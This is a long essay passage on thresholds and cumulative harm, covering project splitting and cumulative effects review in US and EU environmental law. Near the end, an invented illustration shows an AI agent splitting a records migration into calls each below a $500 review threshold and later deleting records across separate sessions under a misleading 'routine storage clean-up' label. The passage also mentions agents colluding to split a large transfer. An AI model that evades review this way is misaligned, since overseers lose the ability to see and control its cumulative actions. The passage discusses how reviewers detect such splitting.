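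Any exact limit is arbitrary, because the reasons for choosing roughly a certain number are often too vague to rule out a slightly higher one, as the University of Reading article notes. An exact number is still useful. Elson describes a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. Adding one stone never seems to turn a pile into a cairn, so he can always put off fetching the next. If a cairn must have exactly fifteen stones, each taking half an hour to fetch, and he has ten hours, he can rest for two and a half hours and must then start.

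A slightly wrong limit also does little harm. In Elson's model, stopping two settings too early or too late loses roughly a tenth of the best possible gain, while going six settings too far loses more than the entire gain. Andreou's later work, as Budolfson describes it, sorts outcomes into broad categories such as fantastic and terrible, and a limit only has to keep the total out of the bad ones. When the right number is uncertain, there is a good case for starting low, because people can raise a limit that proves too strict. They will have missed some benefits in the meantime, but lowering a lax limit will not bring back what they have already lost.

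The other objection is that people will reconsider when they reach the limit, since the next step will look as harmless as the last. Reconsidering is sometimes justified. If the wearer learns that the pain is easier to live with than expected, the best stopping point has moved. But the argument that one more step makes no difference already applied when the wearer chose the limit, and it will apply again after every increase. A reviewer can therefore ask what has changed since the wearer chose the limit, and compare the proposed new total with the old one instead of looking only at the next step.

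People can also make a limit harder to abandon. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the more ordinary example of a worker who signs up for automatic pension deposits, with a month's notice to leave and a penalty for early withdrawals. An approver can similarly give the power to raise the limit to someone who does not gain from the next step.

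## Deciding which steps count as one action

Reviewers have to decide what an action includes before they can compare it with a threshold. The applicant usually proposes the first definition by describing a project in a request for approval. A developer who expects difficulty getting approval for a hundred houses can apply for ten and later apply for the next ten. Dividing one undertaking into parts that reviewers assess separately is called segmentation, or in Europe, project splitting or salami slicing.

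Environmental law lets reviewers treat several steps as one project. If the step in an application depends on other steps, or other steps depend on it, the reviewer compares their combined harm with the threshold. The steps may still go ahead after this review. A rule like this could have caught the colluding agents that split one large transfer into small orders, provided that the reviewer could tell which orders belonged together.

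### The American categories

The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act named three kinds of action for agencies to assess together. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | When actions belong to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | One automatically triggers another that may need a full impact statement, or cannot or will not go ahead without another, or is an interdependent part of a larger action that justifies it | A dam and the only road to its site |
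| Cumulative | Their effects are significant when viewed together with those of other proposed actions | Two unrelated mines proposed on one river |
| Similar | They share features, such as timing or place, that make it useful to assess them together | Weed-spraying in neighbouring forests in the same spring |

The D.C. Circuit explained in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014) that the categories exist to prevent an agency from making a substantial effect legally insignificant by breaking an action into small parts. The Council has since repealed the regulations, and the Supreme Court restricted this kind of review in 2025, but the questions that judges worked out under the old rules can be asked about any series of approvals.

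### A road and the timber it served

Steps most clearly count as one action when neither makes sense without the other. In 1981 the U.S. Forest Service approved a gravel road into the Jersey Jack area, a roadless part of a national forest in Idaho, so that loggers could reach the timber. It assessed the road alone, then each timber sale separately, and found no significant impact each time. Other agencies warned that the road and the logging together would wash sediment into the Salmon River, harming its salmon and trout, and destroy habitat of the endangered Rocky Mountain gray wolf.

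In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required a single impact statement for the road and the timber sales. Hapke (1985), in a commentary also titled *Thomas v. Peterson*, describes it as the first appeals ruling to interpret the 1978 categories. The loggers could not work without the road, and the Forest Service would not have built the road without the logging. The agency had counted the timber as the road's benefit in its own cost-benefit analysis. The court held that a part of a project has "independent utility" only if the agency might reasonably consider building that part alone.

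The Forest Service argued that the timber sales were too uncertain to assess in advance. The judges answered that if the sales were certain enough to justify building a road, they were certain enough to study. The Forest Service also promised that each later assessment would cover the new sale and all earlier ones. Such a running total could have recorded the harm accurately, but the judges thought it would come too late to affect the decision, because once the road existed, only selling timber could recover most of its cost. Treating the steps as one action from the start lets a reviewer reject the whole scheme before much money has been spent on it.

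### Four upgrades to one pipeline

Independent utility is harder to judge when each part does some good by itself. Between 2010 and 2013, the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company laid wider pipe beside the eastern half of an existing gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. It submitted the work to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) as four projects.

| Project | New pipe | Progress |
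|---|---|---|
| 300 Line Project | About 130 miles in eight sections | Approved May 2010, finished November 2011 |
| Northeast Supply Diversification Project | 6.8 miles in one section | Application November 2010 |
| Northeast Project | 40 miles in five sections | Application March 2011, approved May 2012 |
| MPP Project | 7.9 miles in one section | Application December 2011 |

The 300 Line Project left seven gaps in the new pipe, and the other three projects filled all seven. FERC nevertheless assessed the Northeast Project on its own and found no significant impact. Delaware Riverkeeper Network and two other environmental groups challenged the approval. By their count, the Northeast Project cleared 265 acres of forest, while the four projects together permanently removed 628.

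FERC argued that the Northeast Project was useful in its own right because the company had sold the extra capacity to its own set of customers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, concluded that the project was useful but lacked independent utility. Gas entered the eastern half at one end and flowed through every new section, so no customer drew gas from the Northeast Project alone. The finances were linked too. The 300 Line Project had needed 130 miles of pipe to add 350,000 units of daily capacity, while the Northeast Project needed only 40 miles to add 636,000. Tennessee Gas had told FERC that the later work was cheap because of the earlier work, and had asked to combine their costs when setting prices.

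The judges also looked for what courts call "logical termini", the places where it makes sense for a project to end, such as the cities at either end of a highway. FERC replied that no end point on the pipeline was more logical than any other. On that reasoning, the judges said, FERC could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections. When a project has no natural boundaries, an applicant can divide it into pieces small enough to stay under the threshold.

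The judges gave heavy weight to timing. Tennessee Gas said it had not known, when it started the 300 Line Project, that it would end up upgrading the whole eastern half. The judges accepted that this might be true, but they focused on what FERC knew during its review of the Northeast Project. By the time FERC approved that project, the company had completed the 300 Line Project and applied to build the other two. The judges added that if the 300 Line Project had already been running for ten years, the gap would have suggested that the projects were independent.

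The court sent the matter back to FERC in June 2014, after the company had laid the pipe. Judge Janice Rogers Brown observed that the segmentation ruling could only lead to a fuller study of the projects' combined effects, because several of them were already complete. She would have decided the case on FERC's failure to study those effects, and Judge Laurence Silberman agreed that this was the stronger ground. The limit Brown described matters more when the harm is permanent, because a court that treats the projects as one action after they are built can correct the record but can't restore the forest.

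### Later phases that might never happen

The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on segmentation in *O'Reilly v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2007). In 1999 a family in St. Tammany Parish, Louisiana, applied to build a housing estate in three phases on 147 acres, 92 of them wetland. The Environmental Protection Agency and others objected, and the family withdrew the application. In 2000 they applied to build only Phase I, on 82 acres, 40 of them wetland. The Army Corps of Engineers approved it without a full impact statement, citing the smaller scale as one reason the effects would not be significant.

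The trial judge thought the record showed that the family had dropped Phases II and III solely to get the permit. The appeals court for Louisiana and neighbouring states held that this was the wrong question. It used a four-part test, under which reviewers may assess a part separately if it:

- has logical end points;
- has substantial independent utility;
- leaves open the chance to consider alternatives later;
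- does not irretrievably commit federal money to closely related projects.

Phase I could function and turn a profit without the other phases, and nobody had shown that Phases II and III had become formal proposals. About 80% of the land for those two phases was wetland, so the Corps might well judge them differently when it reviewed them.

This result seems generous to a family that had already drawn up all three phases, but if reviewers treated every phase an applicant had ever mentioned as one action, applicants would learn not to mention later phases. The ruling is also easier to defend than a similar ruling would have been in the Idaho case, because building Phase I did not make it wasteful to leave the remaining wetland alone.

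The Corps still lost, because of how it had handled cumulative effects. It had already issued 72 other permits within three miles, covering 401 acres of wetland. It admitted that the combined effects might become major, then asserted without explanation that the protective conditions on all these permits would remove or reduce them. The judges refused to presume that individually insignificant effects would stay insignificant when added together. They also treated Phases II and III as foreseeable development, so the Corps had to include them in the total even though the family could leave them out of the project.

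Deciding whether steps count as one action is easy to confuse with adding up their cumulative effects. A court joins steps based on whether one depends on another, but adds up their effects based on whether they harm the same place, regardless of who takes the steps or why.

### Size thresholds in Europe

American judges mostly ask whether an agency improperly divided a particular project, while European judges have also asked whether the threshold for requiring an assessment encourages splitting projects. A 1985 European directive makes an environmental assessment compulsory for the largest projects, such as motorways and nuclear power stations. For many smaller kinds of project, each country decides which need an assessment, either case by case or by setting thresholds.

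Ireland set its assessment thresholds by area: 70 hectares for planting new forest, 100 for reclaiming land and 50 for extracting peat. The rules gave some protection against project splitting, because they counted an applicant's new forest together with any adjacent land planted by or for the same applicant in the previous three years. But several developers could each plant just under 70 hectares side by side without any of them needing an assessment.

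The European Commission, which enforces EU law, took Ireland to court. One of its examples was the Burren, a limestone landscape rich in rare plants and archaeological remains. A survey there had found 59 sites where people had recently cleared land for pasture, covering 256 hectares in all. The average site was about 4 hectares, far below the 100-hectare threshold, and no one had assessed any of them. Ireland replied that the cleared land was a tiny part of the Burren's 30,000 hectares, and that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds.

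The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999) rejected both arguments. The judges held that a country may exempt every project of a given type only if those projects, taken together, are unlikely to have significant effects. A threshold based on size alone fails this test unless the country also prevents the splitting of projects. The Commission did not have to wait for proof of damage, because the defect was already clear from the wording of the Irish rules and the directive exists to prevent harm. Anyone who sets a threshold can run the same check in advance by adding up the effects of everything it would exempt.

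The judges also objected that the Irish thresholds ignored the nature and location of projects. Planting trees on active blanket bog, a rare kind of peatland, permanently destroys the bog, so even a small plantation there can have a significant effect. Agence Europe reports that in 2023 the court applied similar reasoning to a building project in Vienna, ruling that the need for an assessment cannot depend on size alone.

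The CJEU considered splitting again in *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008). Madrid had divided the refurbishment of almost its entire ring road into 15 projects, only one of which exceeded the regional threshold of five kilometres. Some estimates suggested that the complete scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25%. The city denied that it had intended to avoid the directive, but the court did not need to settle that question. It held that splitting must not be used to defeat the directive's purpose, and that projects likely to have significant effects together must not all escape assessment.

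However, splitting a project is not always unlawful. Italian law limits each offshore exploration permit to 750 square kilometres, and Courthouse News reports that Global Petroleum, an Australian company, applied for four adjoining permits covering about 3,000 in total. In *Judgment in Case C-110/20 Regione Puglia* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed one company to hold several adjoining permits, provided that the authorities gave all companies fair access and assessed the cumulative effect. Stangl, in *'Salami Slicing' of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive*, found this unsurprising because the EU's licensing rules give countries wide discretion. Permits can thus be separate for licensing while the authorities assess their environmental effects together.

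The European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022) also sets out European judges' rule for approvals that come in stages. If a main decision sets limits on later decisions, the authority must assess the whole project before making the main decision. It may wait only if it cannot yet identify all the effects. In 2015, for example, Belgium passed a law that restarted a closed nuclear power station for almost ten years. The operators still needed further permits, but the judges held that the assessment should in principle have come before the law, because the law had already settled the project's essential features.

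### Where the tests fail

Tests of dependence cannot group the actions of unrelated people. The farmers who cleared the Burren, for example, did not need each other's fields. Actions by different people or organizations can be grouped if they share a purpose. In *Alpine Lakes Protection Soc'y v. U.S. Forest Serv*, reported in Environmental Law Reporter, a court connected a public road permit with a private company's logging because the road's sole purpose was to serve the company. Without a shared purpose, only a study of cumulative effects will account for the total effect.

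Some harm also accumulates without anyone submitting a project for review. The Commission complained that intensive sheep farming had badly degraded 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. The court agreed that sheep farming had grown without restraint and might be harmful, but held that the Commission had not shown it was a "project" under the directive. A farmer who adds a few sheep each year never files an application, so reviewers have no applications to group together.

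Reviewers cannot group a step with later ones that nobody has thought of yet, so when a later step is proposed, they need a rule for how far to look back. The American judges said that a gap of ten years would have pointed towards reviewing the pipeline projects separately, and Ireland looked back three years. Such gaps are good evidence that the steps had separate purposes, since people who wait ten years probably did not need the second step. But permanent harm adds up regardless of the gap, because forest that a company cleared for a pipeline ten years ago is still missing when it clears the next strip.

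The tests also depend on how applicants describe their purposes. Almost any step has a purpose of its own if it is described narrowly enough, and FERC presented each pipeline project as a service to different customers. Judges dealt with this problem by relying on documents the parties had written for other readers. In the Idaho case, they used a letter in which one forest official told another that the coming timber sales depended on the road, and in the pipeline case, they used the company's request about prices. Applicants often reveal what a step is for when they have to justify its cost to a funder.

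Treating too many steps as one action is also a risk. In an earlier case about widening a highway near Washington, the D.C. Circuit noted that every part of a road network helps traffic on the other parts. If that were enough to join them, no road project could count as independent. Judges can also disagree about similar facts. In a dispute in Montana's Yaak area, a trial court held that a road and timber sales were not connected (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). Two years later, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Forest Service had handled the road and related sales unlawfully (Environmental Law Reporter, *Save the Yaak Comm. v. Block*, 1988).

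### An illustration with twenty tool calls

In this invented example, a small museum asks an AI agent to move its membership records to a new supplier and to book an advert for the summer fair. The agent is allowed to cause a residual loss of up to $500 per tool call without review. The old supplier requires customers to empty their accounts before they cancel.

| Calls | Action | Residual loss |
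|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Read the old records and both suppliers' terms | None |
| 7 | Pay the new supplier's non-refundable set-up fee | $400 |
| 8–11 | Copy the records in four batches | None, since the agent can delete the copies |
| 12–15 | Delete the old records in four batches | $300 each, for staff notes that the new system cannot store |
| 16 | Cancel the old contract | $350 in forfeited fees |
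| 17–18 | Email members about their new logins in two batches | $100 each, from members who give up and leave |
| 19 | Buy the advert, with no refund | $450 |
| 20 | Check that the new records open | None |

No call exceeds $500, so a reviewer who applies the threshold to each call will never see the plan, and the losses will total $2,600.

The four deletions are the easiest steps to count as one action. Nobody would set out to delete only a quarter of the membership records, and no break between batches is a more logical place to stop than another. Together the deletions cost $1,200. The other steps in the move are connected too. The agent cannot copy the records without paying the set-up fee, should not delete them before copying them, and cannot cancel the contract until it has deleted them. The emails make sense only if the records move. Counted as one action, the whole move costs $2,150,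 more than four times the threshold.

The advert has independent utility because the museum would want it even if the records stayed where they were. A test of dependence therefore counts it separately, and at $450 it passes. A reviewer using the "similar actions" category might still group it with the move, since the same agent is spending the same museum's money on the same afternoon. The categories can lead to different classifications of the same call, but here the move needs review with or without the advert.

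The review should come between calls 6 and 7. Once the museum has paid the set-up fee, it will be inclined to finish the move to get something for its money, as the Forest Service would have been with its road. The first six calls can run before the review because they change nothing, and they show how many staff notes the museum would lose. This fits the European rule that an authority may delay an assessment only for effects it cannot yet identify.

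Treating the four deletion calls as one action can also change what the reviewer decides. Suppose an employee could save all the staff notes by hand for $500. That is more than the $300 lost in each deletion, so a reviewer who saw the deletions one at a time would reject the idea all four times, even though it would prevent a total loss of $1,200.

The plan is harder to judge when its steps are spread over time. Suppose the museum copies its records in May and decides to run both systems for a while. The reviewer can judge the copying separately, since a second set of records is useful as a backup, and on the reasoning in *O'Reilly* can leave the deletions until someone proposes them. In October the agent deletes one batch a week, each in a new session with its own short plan, under the heading "routine storage clean-up". To treat these deletions as one action, the reviewer needs a record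 of earlier sessions and has to check what each call does as well as how the agent describes it. A budget could count the same total however the agent divided the work, so that splitting it gained nothing, but the reviewer could still miss the chance to save the notes.

Suppose the fundraising department's own agent is deleting old donor letters, at a loss of $400 per deletion. It would delete them whether or not the membership records moved, so no test of dependence connects the two jobs, even though the same museum bears both losses.

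## Adding the effects of other projects and actors

The jobs of the museum's two agents are like unrelated projects under environmental law, which agencies review separately while adding up their effects. American agencies call this cumulative effects analysis.

The concern is as old as the National Environmental Policy Act. A 1969 Senate report criticized officials for still making important decisions "in small but steady increments" that repeated old mistakes. *History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA* (Schultz, 2012) traces the first appeals ruling on the subject to 1975. The Army Corps of Engineers had studied a plan to dump waste off the coast of Connecticut on its own, although several public and private bodies had applied to dump there or nearby. The court required the proposals to be studied together.

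### The 1978 definition

The Council on Environmental Quality wrote this duty into its regulations in 1978. It defined a cumulative impact as the impact of an action "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever takes them. Under another clause, quoted in *Grand Canyon Trust v. Federal Aviation Administration* (D.C. Circuit, 2002), an action was significant if an agency could reasonably expect a significant cumulative impact.

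A per-action threshold applies only to the harm from the project under review, but under the 1978 rules the agency had to ask whether the combined harm from that project and everything else affecting the same place was significant. A project with a tiny effect of its own could therefore need a full impact statement because of what other people had done.

The rule against splitting instead joins several projects into one action with one review. The difference mattered in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted a single impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The Supreme Court refused to require one because nobody had proposed a regional coal programme. Schultz points out that the club could instead have challenged the statement for one coal project for leaving out the effects of the others.

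Agencies have to put "cumulative actions" into one statement only if someone has proposed them, but a study of cumulative effects also includes foreseeable developments that no one has proposed yet. In *Fritiofson v. Alexander* (1985), the Army Corps of Engineers had approved the filling of part of a wetland on Galveston Island, Texas. The loss within the permit area was biologically minor, but the Fifth Circuit told the Corps to include the development it could expect elsewhere on the island, even without specific proposals.

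### The steps of an analysis

The D.C. Circuit took a list of steps from the Galveston case. The agency identifies the area the project will affect, the project's effects there, the other actions that affect the same area, the effects of those actions, and the overall result if all these effects accumulate. The Council's handbook adds that the analysis should start from the resource at risk rather than from the project, and follow natural boundaries such as a river basin instead of county lines.

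In this invented example, a quarry company wants to clear 12 hectares of woodland where a rare owl breeds.

| Step | Decision | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | What could the project harm? | The owls' breeding woodland |
| Area | Where does the harm matter? | The valley this group of owls uses, which once had 800 hectares of woodland |
| Period | How far back and forward should the study look? | From the first clearing until the woodland could grow back |
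| Other actions | What have others done, and what will they probably do? | Farms and roads have taken 150 hectares, approved houses will take 50, and a farmer will probably clear another 32 |
| Combined effect | What is the total with the project? | 232 + 12 = 244 hectares, or 30.5% |
| Significance | Can the resource bear it? | Biologists expect the owls to die out once 30% of the woodland, or 240 hectares, has gone |

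The quarry clears 1.5% of the woodland, which on its own would fall below almost any threshold. Together with the other clearings, it leaves too little woodland for the owls to survive in the valley.

Most of the steps involve a choice that could reverse this result. If the agency dismisses the farmer's plans as speculative, the total is 212 hectares and the owls look safe. If it compares the loss of 244 hectares with the county's 20,000 hectares of woodland, the loss is only 1.2%. If it looks back only ten years, it leaves out most of the old clearings, so the result also depends on how the baseline treats past damage.

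Courts have rejected some of these choices. The Interior Department had studied the effects of offshore drilling on whales and salmon separately within each planning area. In 1988, the D.C. Circuit required it to study the combined effects, because the same animals migrated through several areas. In an Alaskan case, the Ninth Circuit held that the Forest Service could not divide its analysis by area or postpone it until the next revision of its forest plan.

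Simple addition can also be the wrong method because, according to the handbook, some effects partly cancel out, while others, such as those of certain pesticides, do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. The biologists in the example know the level at which the resource fails, but often nobody does. In such cases, the Council advised agencies to compare the total with a national, regional or local goal. This is workable, but only if someone has set a goal.

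### Aircraft noise over Zion National Park

The city of St. George, Utah, wanted to replace its airport, about 25 miles from Zion National Park. In January 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the plan after a short assessment in which it found no significant noise in the park. The FAA had compared the flights from a new airport with those the old one would have handled anyway. The table shows daily flights near or over the park on established routes, with traffic from other airports held constant.

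| | 2008 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| From St. George, if it keeps the old airport | 48 | 67 |
| From St. George, with the new airport | 54 | 69 |
| Increase due to the new airport | 6 | 2 |
| From other airports | 250 | 250 |
| Total with the new airport | 304 | 319 |

The FAA concluded that the new airport would add only about 2% to the flights over the park. It discussed cumulative effects in one sentence, stating that no known factors could cause any.

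Grand Canyon Trust, an environmental group, challenged the approval. The judges said the FAA's work might be "a splendid incremental analysis", but held that it did not show whether another 2% would be significant. They quoted a 1972 ruling that one more factory could be "the straw that breaks the back of the environmental camel". The FAA had not added up the noise already in the park, and had left out the 250 daily flights from other airports, the sightseeing tours, and the planned growth of other airports in the region.

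The FAA argued that it had to count other projects only if they were closely intertwined with the new airport. The judges answered that this test is for deciding which projects belong in one impact statement, and that an agency must still measure the total noise in a place. The FAA also defended its comparison with the old airport as a standard benchmark. The judges held that the agency still had to consider cumulative effects when it used that benchmark.

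The FAA had a point, because its decision controlled only six of the 304 flights, and refusing the new airport would have left the park almost as noisy. But how much those six flights matter depends on the other 298. A plane passing overhead reached 45 to 65 decibels, while the background was often just above 20. If visitors can tolerate 300 such interruptions a day and not many more, six matter a good deal.

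The court did not decide whether the noise was significant. It sent the case back so that the FAA could work out the total.

### Two housing plans and one road

The EU's 1992 Habitats Directive has a similar rule for protected wildlife sites. An authority must carry out a detailed assessment of any plan or project likely to have a significant effect on such a site, either alone or "in combination with" others. The High Court's *Wealden v SSCLG* (2017) shows what can go wrong when authorities apply a threshold to each plan separately to decide whether it is likely to have a significant effect.

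The site was Ashdown Forest in south-east England, whose heathland is vulnerable to nitrogen pollution from traffic. Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, had told the local councils that a plan needed no detailed assessment if it added fewer than 1,000 vehicles a day to roads within 200 metres of the forest. It treated that much extra traffic as equivalent to about 1% of the pollution level used as the benchmark for harm to the habitat.

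Wealden District Council's housing plan would add 950 vehicles a day to one stretch of the A26, which was low enough for the plan to pass. A later plan by Lewes District Council and the South Downs National Park Authority would add 190 to the same stretch, and it also passed. Together the plans would add 1,140 vehicles a day. Wealden challenged the later plan in court.

Natural England maintained that the threshold was low enough to allow for combinations, since many plans were unlikely to affect the same place at the same time. This can be a sensible way to set a threshold, but only if someone knows where damage begins and how many plans there are. The judge, Mr Justice Jay, found no scientific basis for Natural England's confidence, and both traffic figures were already known. The government's lawyer accepted that a single plan adding 1,050 vehicles would have needed a detailed assessment.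 The judge saw no logical difference if the vehicles came from two districts, because the cars and the nitrogen dioxide were the same.

A consultancy that had advised Lewes warned that this reasoning could make the law unworkable. It argued that if every contribution counted, no authority could approve anything that caused even one car journey until it had considered every plan in the region. The judge replied that planners can ignore very small effects. If each plan added 20 vehicles, it would take 50 plans to reach 1,000, and a planner might reasonably think that unlikely. He conceded that this would not resolve every case.

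His answer creates a second, lower threshold, which is safe only while small plans remain rare. That is a fair assumption for housing plans, because each one takes a council years to prepare.

Wealden had missed the deadline for challenging Lewes's adoption of the plan, so the judge could only quash policies within the national park. Housing there accounted for just 49 of the 1,140 vehicles. Wealden's 950 and Lewes's 141 came to 1,091, which exceeded the threshold without the park's share. The judge thought that ruling out the park's contribution for this reason took too narrow a view of the directive, and he quashed two of the plan's housing policies for the park's area.

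An authority may therefore have to assess a total that others have already pushed over the threshold. This protects the site but disadvantages authorities that plan later. Wealden had used 950 of the 1,000 vehicles before the second plan existed, and it could not model its neighbours' plans then because they were less advanced. The inspector who examined Wealden's plan in 2012 noticed that this left "very little headroom" and supported restricting further development in the north of the district, but he was in effect keeping a running total for Wealden alone.

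The ruling also made screening much stricter. The threshold had been 1,000 vehicles a day, but Mid Sussex District Council, a nearby authority, concluded that until it received new guidance, only plans that added no net traffic through the forest should pass.

Even the combined figure of 1,140 covered only new traffic. The centre of the forest was already receiving far more nitrogen than its habitats could withstand, so the threshold limited how much each plan could worsen an existing problem.

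### The American rules since 2020

The Council on Environmental Quality deleted the 1978 definition in 2020, during President Trump's first term, as part of a broad revision of its regulations. In 2022, under President Biden, the Council restored three parts of the 1978 text. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* lists cumulative impacts among the subjects of that change.

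Trump removed the legal basis for all the regulations in January 2025 by revoking the 1977 presidential order behind them. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations with an interim rule the next month, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The Council reasoned that without the order it might have no power to bind other agencies. It received about 108,000 comments, roughly 90,000 of them form letters, and changed nothing in response.

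In May 2025 the Supreme Court also decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. According to the Council, the Court found that lawsuits had turned a modest procedural duty into a serious obstacle and that agencies were writing ever longer impact statements for fear of being sued. The Court told lower courts to defer substantially to an agency's reasonable conclusions. Courts can therefore still reject an analysis, but they have less freedom to fault an agency for where it draws the boundary of that analysis.

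Agencies now follow their own procedures, and many published new ones in the summer of 2025. The FAA, whose policy the judges had cited against it in the Zion case, replaced its procedures that June. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* reports that in February 2026 the Interior Department rescinded more than 80% of its regulations under the act, including the requirement to analyze cumulative impacts. The department now keeps its policies in a handbook, which it can change more easily than a regulation.

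Congress has since changed the act itself. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. The version that senators introduced in September would have departed most sharply from the 1978 definition. Waters's *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (2026) says that agencies preparing full impact statements would have left out effects that were separate in time or place, or that related to separate existing or future projects. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) reports that senators amended the bill before passing it. If the clause survived unchanged, an agency would have to ignore most of the effects that a cumulative effects analysis used to add up.

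Other parts of the act weaken the duty, regardless of what happened to that clause. Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that fewer projects will need a review. The September text, for example, set a per-action threshold by exempting Corps of Engineers water projects costing less than $50 million, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026).

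The act also limits lawsuits. Opponents generally have 150 days to sue, and they must have commented on the project and allege direct harm. Direct harm may be difficult to allege for someone whose complaint is about the total effect of many projects. If opponents win, the court can send the analysis back to the agency but must leave the approval in place, and the project can continue while the agency corrects its work. If this rule had applied in 2002, St. George could have kept building its airport while the FAA counted the flights.

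The court rulings of 1972 and 1975 still have some force because they came before the regulations and rested on the statute. In the Zion case, the judges remarked that even if there were no regulations, it would be hard to see how an agency could find noise insignificant without knowing how much there already was. That argument is still logically sound, but an agency now risks much less by ignoring it.

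### How well the rules worked

Many agencies did not follow the 1978 rules while they were in force. The check of 89 short assessments from 1992 found that only 22 discussed cumulative effects, and 19 of those covered only some of the resources affected. Schultz cites a 1997 review that found that fewer than half of the assessments it examined analyzed cumulative effects at all.

One reason is that the work is difficult. Almost twenty years after issuing the regulations, the Council conceded in its handbook that there was still no generally accepted method. In a survey published in 2003, practitioners listed cumulative effects among the subjects they most needed training in. The information is also scattered. By one official estimate, decisions by more than 400 agencies could affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

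The Forest Service's record in court points the same way. Schultz examined every federal appeals ruling from 1998 to 2009 on the agency's treatment of cumulative effects. Challenges increased over the period, and the people who brought them had considerable success. In the Ninth Circuit, the Forest Service faced and lost more of these cases than any other public land agency. Opponents complained, among other things, that it had:

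- given too little detail or reasoning;
- left out past or foreseeable projects;
- chosen the wrong area;
- postponed the analysis;
- ignored the combined effects of projects that it had exempted from review.

Court cases are a poor sample of ordinary practice, because opponents sue over the projects they dislike most and the analyses they think are weakest. The Forest Service also manages a lot of land in the western states, so it would face many lawsuits there even if its work were no worse than other agencies'. The two document reviews are better evidence of what agencies normally did, but they are about thirty years old and covered only short assessments.

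None of these studies measured whether the duty protected any forest, river or species. That would require a comparison with similar places where agencies had no such duty. In 1997 the Council, which had good reason to defend its own regulations, wrote that the environment was still changing in unintended and unwanted ways. It largely blamed the small effects that the regulations were supposed to address, though the changes might have been worse without them.

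### Delay and paperwork

Critics say that the duty mostly produces delay and paperwork. WHYY's *House passes bill to speed up energy, infrastructure permits* reports that reviews under the act often take five years or more. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in December 2026 that permitting was holding up more than a trillion dollars' worth of projects. Delaying a wind farm, or the power line that would connect it to the grid, can also harm the environment.

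Cumulative effects analysis can add to the burden. For a single mining project, the Council's handbook lists 26 other public projects by four agencies as relevant, along with twelve environmental issues. The regulations never settled how far an agency should look, so opponents could nearly always name another project it had missed. An agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason to include everything, and readers may then struggle to find the total effect in hundreds of pages.

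But the five-year figure covers the whole review and does not show how much of that time went into cumulative effects. The Council also told agencies to concentrate on the important effects and said the aim was a better decision rather than a perfect analysis. It never demanded exhaustive studies. If information was missing, agencies had to explain the gap but did not have to carry out new research.

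Leaving the analysis out can also cause delay. The FAA approved the St. George airport in January 2001 after devoting one sentence to cumulative effects, and sixteen months later the court sent the assessment back. In the Ashdown Forest case, the step missing at the screening stage was adding 950 and 190.

Much of the remaining work is repetition. If two companies apply to clear land in the same valley, both assessments need the same list of earlier clearings, and under a project-by-project system that list has to be compiled twice. An agency that kept a permanent record for each valley could add each new project to the existing total. This would address much of the complaint about paperwork, but the agency would still have to estimate future projects and settle disputes about what counts as significant.

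### What agencies may do with the total

Even a quick and accurate analysis does not limit the harm, because the National Environmental Policy Act allows agencies to approve damaging projects. In the quarry example, an agency could publish the figure of 244 hectares, acknowledge that the owls would probably die out, and approve the quarry anyway. If it did the same for the next applicant, the woodland would continue to shrink.

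Disclosure can still change decisions. An official may not want to sign a document that predicts the loss of a species, and opponents can use the prediction in an election or in a lawsuit under a different law. But this depends on someone with power caring about the total harm. The Habitats Directive comes closer to a binding limit. Once a detailed assessment is needed, the authority must normally be certain that a plan will not damage the protected site before approving it.

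In the United States, an agency that approves too many projects will also find it harder to reverse its decisions. The National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* explains that the 2026 act generally bars agencies from revoking or substantially changing the permits of fully authorized projects if those permits were in effect on 6 November 2026 or came later. One exception lets an agency act on new information about harm that is immediate, specific and urgent, if other conditions are also met. Slow damage from many projects will rarely fit that description. Another exception covers action under any applicable law or regulation, and could be much broader, depending on how courts interpret it. In a lawsuit over a revoked permit, the agency must prove that an exception applies. If it fails, it may have to pay the permit holder's legal fees and the costs of the delay. An agency that adds up the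 harm only after issuing the permits may therefore be unable to act on the total.

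## Choosing the baseline from which change is measured

Even an agency that adds up harm in time has to choose a baseline, the state of the world against which a reviewer measures an action's effect. Suppose developers apply for twenty permits, one after another, in a 1,000-hectare marsh, and each permit allows them to drain 5% of the remaining marsh.

| Permit | Marsh before (hectares) | Loss (hectares) | Loss as a share of the marsh at that time | Share of the original marsh lost so far |
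|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 815 | 41 | 5% | 23% |
| 10th | 630 | 32 | 5% | 40% |
| 20th | 377 | 19 | 5% | 64% |

A reviewer who compares each permit with the marsh as it stands will see a 5% loss every time. Each permit also seems milder than the last, because it removes fewer hectares. Yet after 20 permits, only about 36% of the marsh (0.95²⁰) is left. A reviewer who measured from the original 1,000 hectares and would not accept a total loss above 30% would have refused the seventh permit.

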